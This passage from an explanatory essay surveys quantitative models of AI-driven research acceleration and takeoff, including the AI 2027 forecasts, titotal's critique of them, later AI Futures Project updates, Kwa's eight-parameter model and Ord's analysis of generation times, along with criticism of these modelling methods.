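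The full model also includes an economic loop, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues give a version of the condition in which the loops' contributions again add up. If a 1% improvement in AI capabilities raises output by 0.5%, and 1% more training computation and data improves capabilities by 0.8%, this loop contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other loops then need to contribute only 0.6 to reach the threshold of 1. The same loop can operate within one company, since better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. It is therefore already at work, even though world growth has hardly changed.

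Tasks that AI can't do would weaken all of these loops. Davidson and colleagues conclude that growth can still be superexponential if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, but there is little evidence about which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

### An answer to the question of 2013

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked how much further improvement a mind gains by reinvesting its improvements, but he had little data beyond the fossil record, progress in chips and computer chess. The later models cover only AI software, where part of the answer can be measured. Their central estimates of r suggest that fully automated research would be close to the threshold, and probably somewhat above it, if the effect of a fixed supply of chips is ignored.

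Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to AI research is already enough to make progress accelerate by itself, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities: the return to research effort, the effect of AI capabilities on that effort, and the effect of better algorithms on capabilities. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. By their calculation, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to reach that threshold. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of only about 9% per point.

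The loop therefore had about 60% of the necessary strength in September 2026 and was getting stronger. The estimate is rough, partly because people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds up their work.

The models' results still depend heavily on how they compare smarter AI systems with more numerous ones. Existing estimates of r for AI mostly measure the computation needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the computation needed to run each one. Chan and colleagues assume that a gain of either kind increases the effective workforce proportionally, an assumption they call questionable. Even a huge number of mediocre researchers might never replace one genius, in which case smarter systems would contribute more than the models assume.

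AI may also improve at only some kinds of research. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if it cuts the computation for that process to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts". They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at optimizing algorithms and other work that is easy to check, but not much better at most of the work that people pay for. A software explosion would then have little effect on economic growth.

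The largest extrapolation concerns the size of the workforce. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticizes the usual assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Some problems have to be solved in order, so a million researchers may not have enough useful tasks to work on at once. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, but probably a later one.

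AI companies could settle some of these questions by publishing their records. Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures on how companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI systems that do research. They found no public data on how much companies spend on those AI systems.

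## The AI 2027 forecast model, its critics and its replacement

Most models of automated research start at the point where AI can already do the research. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to predict both when AI would reach that point and what would follow. In its month-by-month scenario, *AI 2027*, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Supporting documents described the simulations behind the dates, and the group replaced the simulations that December after detailed public criticism.

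### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Takeoff in these forecasts begins with a "superhuman coder" and ends with superintelligence. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast the starting date with three professional forecasters from FutureSearch. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that does any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

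The simpler of their two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a software task by how long skilled people need to complete it. An AI system's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time. The best public system had a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Both gave a 40% to 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The simulation then let AI speed up research along the way, which made the forecast date for a superhuman coder earlier.

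The AI 2027 forecasters' preferred method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds an estimated time for each remaining gap, such as working with large codebases or without feedback. The table gives the median dates for a superhuman coder.

| Forecaster | Time horizon method | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
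| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 |

The second column of dates comes from one model, so the five-year spread comes entirely from the numbers that people put into it.

For the takeoff itself, the forecasters listed further milestones and estimated how long human researchers alone would take to get from each to the next. They then shortened each interval according to how much AI would speed up research by that point. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the returns to software research, r, were 2.77 in one part of the calculation and 1.56 in another. Each doubling of research speed therefore took about 0.7 times as long as the last.

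### A curve that becomes infinite after 45 months

The most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. Titotal pointed out that the superexponential curve reaches infinity in a finite time by construction. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so all of them together take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value, and passes any threshold a forecaster might choose.

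A Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. The most likely date did not change because, with Lifland's threshold of 10 years, the lower starting horizon delays the superexponential curve by only eight months. It delays a plain exponential by more than 13 years, and the median moved because more than half of the probability was on curves other than the superexponential.

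Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that growth might be superexponential because going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this for AI systems, which have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The original simulation also included no uncertainty about the 10% figure, which had a large effect on the results.

The curves also fit METR's historical data poorly. When titotal included the research speed-ups, the median superexponential curve did not match the data, and the "exponential" curve, which the speed-ups also made superexponential, matched only loosely. When titotal applied the speed-up formula to past years, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3% to 30%.

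A better fit would not have settled the forecast, because METR had only 11 data points and titotal found two three-parameter curves that fit them about equally well. By 2030, one curve gives an infinite time horizon and the other gives a few months.

The description of the preferred method included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used the forecasters' own guesses for when AI would match the best people. The curve's ceiling was also a guess. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, the fit implied that scores had almost stopped rising. titotal did not believe this result either, but used it to show that no one can tell from early scores where such a curve will level off.

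### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. In a reply under the critique, they conceded that a graph they had shared widely did not represent typical runs of the model. They also withdrew one of their arguments for superexponential growth and agreed that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary.

They disagreed that the forecast was worthless. They thought it was better to estimate important factors that lacked data than to leave them out. They called their model the "least bad" one available and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* agreed with them that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

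In one case, however, checking the model against the past pointed to a real error. Lifland and Kokotajlo had not studied titotal's objections to the speed-up formula closely, and thought the speed-ups looked reasonable. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a note acknowledging a bug in that formula. If AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the factor halfway should have been 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the median about nine months too early. It also explains much of the strange result from running the formula backwards. The intended formula approaches 1 in the past, when AI gave no help, but the faulty one falls below 1, which would mean that early AI tools slowed research down.

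### Three stages in the AI Futures Model

The replacement joins the coding forecast and the takeoff forecast in one simulation. Its main milestones are:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI can do all AI research and development, with judgment as good as the top human researcher's |
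| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI is twice as far above the best people as they are above the median professional |

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The model extends METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute this milestone requires, then simulates how quickly a company reaches it. Progress depends on researchers, chips for experiments and help from AI.

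In the second stage, AI automates "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Faster coding lets a company run experiments sooner, while better taste makes each experiment more valuable. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it takes over coding.

In the third stage, people no longer contribute to AI research. Further gains in coding matter less and less because chips for experiments are scarce, so acceleration depends mainly on research taste. Progress can speed up through better taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Forethought's approach instead relies mostly on trends in software efficiency.

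With Lifland's median values, improvements in taste alone are not enough to make successive doublings of research speed shorter. Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Doublings do get shorter in 38% of the simulations. The supply of chips also grows during takeoff, so progress can continue even when the software feedback loop weakens. In the simulations, the chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence is 26% within a year and 43% within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and its effect on the wider economy.

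Kokotajlo trusted the takeoff results less than the coding dates. He expected little evidence about takeoff to emerge in the following year, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than the model's parameter values.

### Why the coding forecast moved by three to five years

To compare the models, the AI Futures Project ran both with Lifland's median values and the old milestone, the superhuman coder. The old time horizon model gave January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The new one gives December 2031. The larger gap, of about five years, has four causes:

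- less help from AI before the milestone (about two years)
- slower expected growth in a leading company's computing power and staff (about one year)
- the need for chips to run experiments (about one year)
- new parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend (about one year)

The first cause is partly a mistake in the old model, which assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, software would improve twice as fast forever. This amounts to setting β to zero in the ideas production function, so that ideas never get harder to find.

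Most of the five-year difference therefore came from changes to the model rather than from new observations of AI progress. Davidson's 2023 framework had already included diminishing returns and the possibility that a shortage of chips would slow experiments, so the forecasters could have included both in April 2025.

### The forecasts move again in 2026

The next revision, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), instead moved the forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After new AI systems continued the fast trend in time horizons, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

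Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. On an exponential trend with a four-month doubling time, this change alone would bring the date about six months closer. The new requirement rests on his judgment of how useful the system seemed, since METR's data can't show which horizon is long enough.

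In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reduced the reliance on time horizons and added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 would therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

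The required uplift matters less than the required time horizon did. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds only about four months. The present uplift is harder to estimate. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 in an April 2026 survey, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2 and probably missed some of the benefit. With Kokotajlo's other values, the forecast is September 2027 for an uplift of 4 and April 2030 for an uplift of 1.04.

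The group also tried a third method, which extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views. The methods also share one simulation of how AI research progresses, so a mistake in it would affect all three.

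The August update left the medians for coding almost unchanged but made takeoff somewhat slower. Earlier versions assumed that a company benefits from better algorithms immediately, but the revised model requires it to train a new AI system first, which lowers the chance of a very fast takeoff.

The group also found that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in its original scenario. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

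Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model but still disagree about the dates. The model helps them find the source of their disagreement, but they can't use it to settle who is right. Kokotajlo expects research taste to improve faster than Lifland does once AI does the coding. Lifland thinks their biggest difference on coding itself is their intuition about how far recent progress in coding agents will continue. When a reader pointed out that their forecasts were not converging, Lifland called this "somewhat concerning".

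### Eight parameters instead of 33

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, fewer than GATE but still too many for most readers to follow. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa spent about 15 hours building a version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* uses two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f/(1 − f) = (C·S/E)^v

S is software efficiency, L is human research labor, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating 99% of tasks multiplies the effective workforce by 100. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that. L and C follow fixed schedules.

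Kwa keeps the main loop of the larger AI Futures Model, in which better software automates more research and ideas get harder to find. He drops time horizons because he considers them too poorly defined to support the larger model's precise assumptions about them. In that model, the parameter that makes time horizons grow superexponentially can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa also drops research taste as a separate skill, and in his model AI never automates quite 100% of tasks. These choices slow progress, although he makes it easier for labor to replace chips than the larger model does.

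The median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032 in one passage of the note and mid-2032 in another. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

The model is small enough that a reader can check the forecast date by hand. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI does 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year at first, because software improves fivefold and computing power grows 2.6-fold. If that pace stayed constant, AI would reach 99% in about 5.7 years, or late 2031. The forecast for 2032 therefore doesn't require an intelligence explosion, and depends mostly on whether present trends continue for several years and whether the assumed link between effective compute and automation is roughly right.

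The feedback from automation is weak in this model because the exponent on labor, α, is only about 0.2. A workforce 100 times as large raises research output about 2.6-fold. Most of the growth comes from the assumed increase in chips.

The simple model shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't depend on time horizons or superhuman research taste. It is weaker evidence that the date is correct, because Kwa took many of his values from other forecasting models and asking colleagues. The milestones also differ, since an Automated Coder replaces only a company's programmers, while 99% automation covers almost all AI research and is closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher.

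The two models can't be compared on what happens after that. Kwa's equations rule out superexponential growth unless the inputs grow superexponentially, so the lack of an explosion in his results isn't evidence against one. Studying takeoff from automated research to superintelligence still requires something like the larger model's account of research taste, for which there is much less data.

Kwa's simpler model is also hard to test. He wanted to check it against earlier years, as titotal had done with AI 2027, but AI did too little of the research before 2025 for such a test to be informative. He suggests measuring uplift repeatedly and recording which tasks AI takes over each year, which would help determine f and v. His forecast date is most sensitive to v and β, though even a β of 0.9, near the top of his range, delays the median only to 2034.

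## Criticisms of the modeling method

Kwa could check how much his forecast changed when he varied a parameter, but this does not test the equations themselves. Some critics think the problem is more fundamental and lies in assumptions that most takeoff models share.

### When the form of the equation decides the result

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* partly to find out which conclusions depend on the choice of equation. Under the usual rule, dA/dt = k·A^m, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by some date. Ord replaces A^m with a general function f(A). Each small gain in A then takes a time of 1/f(A) per unit gained, and adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

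t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is A^1.5 and A starts at 1, growth reaches a singularity in 2 years. If f(A) is A·log A, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity, as Moravec had found for a similar rule.

Ord suggests that such a rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to log A, because having more colleagues to learn from makes each slightly more productive. Ord admits that this is a narrow case, since even a weak tendency for ideas to get harder to find would slow growth further.

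The two rules would be hard to tell apart by measurement. When A is about 22,000, A·log A behaves like a power law with m = 1.1. A modeler who measured this exponent and assumed a power law would predict a singularity. On the predicted date, A would still be finite, but it would be about 29 million times larger than when the modeler measured it, so the error, though mathematically important, would probably matter very little to people living through the growth.

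### Generation time

In the usual equations, every improvement speeds up research instantly. In practice, developers have to build an AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it is fixed, a singularity is impossible, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount of progress.

The table compares one-year generations, each of which adds A² to A, with generations that halve in length and add only 1.

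| Generations completed | Years passed, one-year generations | A, adding A² each time | Years passed, halving generations | A, adding 1 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 42 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,806 | 1.875 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,263,442 | 1.938 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | about 10²⁰⁸ | 1.998 | 11 |

Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one year. In the third column, A has only doubled by then, and although it later grows enormously, it stays finite. In the last column, A barely grows in each generation, but it passes every finite number before year 2 because infinitely many generations fit into two years.

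A singularity occurs only if generation time shrinks quickly enough. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. Shrinking doubling times, which many takeoff models report, are not enough either. With one-year generations, A doubles about 11 times during the fifth year, but there is no singularity because generation time stays constant.

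Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, proved a similar result for the ideas production function. If AI research labor depends on the software of a few months ago instead of today's, no value of r produces a singularity. Growth can still be explosive. With a three-month delay and the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues estimated, log A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so software that had become a million times as efficient would be a trillion times as efficient about six months later.

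Roodman had already observed in 2020 that time lags would prevent infinite output. Ord adds a forecast that progress will accelerate while generation times (how long each round of improvement takes) fall, settle into fast exponential growth once they can fall no further, and eventually level off. A round can take seconds when developers improve the tools around an existing model, but training a model takes months and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades.

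The best reply to Ord's criticism is that takeoff models can be useful without predicting a singularity, and Ord agrees. He points out that AI could make research ten times as fast without any further acceleration, which would still produce a decade of progress each year. His criticism counts against predicted singularity dates much more than against the possibility of a fast takeoff.

### What A measures

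Recent models mostly measure the efficiency of AI software, because researchers can count computation. Treating efficiency as a substitute for intelligence implies that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

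Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computation. A self-sustaining software explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back. If only capability improves, developers have to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. Separating the two improves on using a single measure, but Tadepalli still treats better work and more work as interchangeable within each task.

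Intelligence is hard to measure directly, because even people who agree on how to rank AI systems may disagree about the distances between them. Whether progress counts as superexponential can therefore depend on the scale used. In chess, for example, a linear rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Similarly, if a quantity grows as a double exponential, its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly.

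This kind of rescaling does not remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite also becomes infinite. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If a system stops making mistakes, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate is only 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, and such a system might still be worse than people at learning or creative work. The infinite horizons in the original AI 2027 simulation were therefore not absurd in themselves, but they would not have demonstrated superintelligence.

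Statisticians already measure gross world product, but its measured growth can depend on the order in which products are invented. In an interview with Epoch AI, Philip Trammell described two histories of the US economy that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, except that in one of them the iPhone arrives in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. Measured growth over the 75 years can differ between the two histories because statisticians weight each product by its share of spending at the time, and the order of inventions changes those shares.

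The same weighting could keep an explosion from showing up in measured growth. Because of Baumol's cost disease, new products that are still scarce could dominate the statistics even after full automation. Trammell doubts this would hold measured growth near today's rate indefinitely, but thinks it could plausibly look modest for a while as the world changed dramatically.

Modelers can avoid part of the problem by measuring effects on research instead of intelligence itself. When Cunningham and colleagues calculated the strength of the feedback loop, the size of a point on their capability index didn't affect the result. If each point were twice as large, it would raise research productivity by twice as much, but better algorithms would add half as many points. This works for the loop's present strength, but to forecast its future strength, a modeler still has to assume how these effects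 will change.

### Reliance on Jones's growth model

Trammell told Epoch AI that there had been "a lot of anchoring" on Jones's growth model. In that model, technology advances slowly only because research inputs are scarce, so a huge supply of AI researchers produces very fast progress.

Growth models in the tradition of the economist Joseph Schumpeter add another constraint. Companies pay for an innovation only if they can profit from it before a competitor replaces it. If innovations come too quickly, nobody can recover the cost of the next one. Trammell sees a hint of this in the market for language models, where customers soon switch to whichever model is best. Some Schumpeterian models also assume that research requires only capital. Taken literally, they imply that automating research would change nothing. Trammell thinks this goes too far and that, if one has to choose, Jones's model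 is closer to the truth.

The alternative theory would also change how to interpret β. Suppose a company spends billions on research to win customers from a rival that would have served them almost as well. Research spending rises but productivity barely changes, so a modeler using Jones's equation concludes that ideas have become harder to find. Trammell cites work by the economist James Bessen and a coauthor that explains much of the past century's data this way. He isn't sure they are right, but if they are, the β of about 3 for the US economy partly measures competition between companies and is a poor guide to how hard discoveries would be for AI researchers.

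Trammell's main criticism of Jones's equation, and that of Epoch AI's essay on parallelization, is that it puts no limit on how much research people can do at once. But Trammell warns that correcting this error could lead to forecasts of either slower or faster progress. Human researchers lose time communicating with one another. A single AI system ten times as large might avoid this loss and accomplish more than ten smaller ones.

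Many takeoff models also divide work into separate tasks. Pamela Mishkin, then at OpenAI, gave Trammell an example of how this can mislead. She had to explain a problem to him by email and then discuss it on a call. An AI system might have written the email faster, but writing it herself prepared her for the call. In a task model, the email would count as automatable, but automating it would save no time until AI could also handle the call. The benefits of automation may therefore arrive later and more suddenly than task models predict.

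Jones's model has remained in use partly because it is simple and roughly fits the past. Trammell still considers it useful for forecasts that don't go far beyond the data, although forecasts of advanced AI usually do. In a 2021 report, Davidson considered several other growth theories before settling mainly on this one, so the reliance on it was not simply an oversight.

Agreement between the models is weaker evidence because modelers borrow numbers as well as equations. Two models may agree because they use the same guess. For example, Tadepalli took the elasticity between research tasks from GATE, Epoch AI took GATE's threshold for full automation from Bio Anchors, and Kwa took many of his values from earlier forecasts.

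### Precise distributions from uncertain inputs

A Monte Carlo analysis can make such guesses look like measurements. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of six inputs, and 49% of them met both conditions for a software explosion. With that many draws, the random error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the inputs themselves are far less certain. Published estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Dividing by the growth of research labor gives an r of 0.1 for the lowest estimate and 1.4 for the highest, so the choice of estimate can determine the result.

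The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it "is not the probability" of one. The data also come from different periods. Research labor is measured mostly since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

Averages can be even more misleading. Li and colleagues fitted a distribution to a 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09. In the version of their model without delays, r exceeds 1 in 74% of cases, and the median wait for a singularity in those cases is 17 months. But 15% of the waits are longer than five years, 7% are longer than ten, and the average is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 put the singularity arbitrarily far away. The average date from a simulation would therefore tend to get later as more cases were simulated.

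Some inputs have no published range. Davidson's 2023 model and GATE both assume that a certain amount of training computation is enough to automate every task, then draw a curve from current AI to that point. Trammell calls the curve "totally made up" and also doubts the endpoint. He would rather record which tasks AI has completely automated, track how their share of all tasks changes as models grow, and extend the trend. He praises METR's time horizons as the first real example of this approach, though they cover a narrow range of work.

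The argument for Monte Carlo analysis is that a single best guess hides even more uncertainty. The method can also show which measurements would reduce uncertainty most. In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. This result also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, but it gives researchers something specific to check.

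### Thorstad's case against sustained self-improvement

In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad challenged the assumption that self-improvement would continue long enough to produce superintelligence. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) places him among the skeptics who think arguments for a singularity rest on poorly supported premises about accelerating growth.

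One argument Thorstad criticizes comes from David Chalmers, another philosopher. Chalmers supposed that a machine somewhat more intelligent than people could design another that exceeds its own intelligence by at least a proportional amount, and that this could be repeated. Thorstad accepts that machines may improve themselves but asks why the gains should stay proportional through so many rounds. Ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up all the others, and physical resources are limited. In his view, the claim that machines will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people is extraordinary, and a few successful rounds would be too little evidence for it.

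Thorstad's objection is a serious problem for any model with a constant r. If r starts above 1, it stays above 1, so the model assumes what Thorstad doubts. A thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, and most estimates of r come from periods when people did the research, so they are weak evidence about the later doublings.

Modelers can answer that β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and that some models also let returns decline. With Forethought's median values, for example, the explosion starts to fade after a 70-fold gain in efficiency, as Thorstad would expect, but that gain could still transform AI research. His argument is therefore much stronger against confident predictions of vast superintelligence than against a short period of very fast progress.

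### How well forecasts have done

The models would be easier to trust if their predictions had a good record, but few people have checked them. The closest thing to a check is a review of general AI forecasts by the writer Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared 18 months of progress with what forecasters, researchers and company leaders had expected.

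| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| An 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters on one panel | Reached in April 2026 |
| $90 billion in combined yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events | $100 billion by July 2026 |
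| AI solves a famous open math problem around 2054 | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters have sometimes been more accurate. In a survey about 2025 results, Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The survey's one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected.

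This record gives models of fast takeoff only limited support. It shows that progress before takeoff can be faster than most people expect, which makes early dates more plausible, but it barely tests the feedback loop. A benchmark score can rise because companies buy more chips, hire more researchers or get help from AI, and only the last of these involves AI improving itself. Todd and most of the other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

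Few of the takeoff models' predictions can be checked yet. Davidson and GATE both made inaccurate forecasts of investment, but those errors concern investor behavior rather than the returns to AI research. *AI 2027* has been more accurate, but most of the events in its scenario so far come before the takeoff. GATE's forecast of 23% world economic growth in 2027 will soon be testable.

Economists have also looked for early signs of explosive growth. Trammell updated the tests that Nordhaus ran on US data and found the trends as flat as before. He also traced spending on products through their supply chains to see how much eventually goes to the owners of machines instead of to workers. If the owners' share for computer chips were close to 100%, factories could make chips with almost no people. The share is about half and has hardly changed, although the figures are several years out of date.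 These tests would give little warning if AI software took off before the rest of the economy changed.

Even with ideal data, an observer might not detect accelerating progress until late. Li and colleagues calculated how many improvements an observer would need to see to distinguish accelerating from steady progress, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. They assumed that the observer knows the starting pace and sees every improvement, whereas real observers have only occasional model releases and noisy test scores. If each improvement doubles the software's efficiency, the observer needs to see about eight or nine, and by then only about a tenth of the expected time before the singularity remains. If each improvement is 1%, their formula implies that about 130 improvements, or less than two doublings, are enough, with about 60% of the time left.

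### The defense of building models anyway

Forecasters who don't use equations still have to assume something about how quickly AI improves and what could slow it down. Equations make these assumptions explicit, as Sandberg argued in 2010. titotal could find faults in the AI 2027 simulations because the forecasters had published their formulas and code. An unexplained prediction of superhuman coders in 2027 would have been much harder to criticize.

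Models can also be useful without producing a credible date. Trammell describes economic theory as "primarily a destructive project", meaning it is best at showing that something people consider inevitable need not happen. Ord, for example, doesn't need an accurate value of m to show that accelerating progress doesn't have to end in a singularity.

The same analysis suggests what to measure. Ord proposes that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the later stage in which it learns from tasks with checkable answers. Tadepalli asks for better data on how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Both figures would be as useful to people who reject the models' forecasts as to people who believe them.
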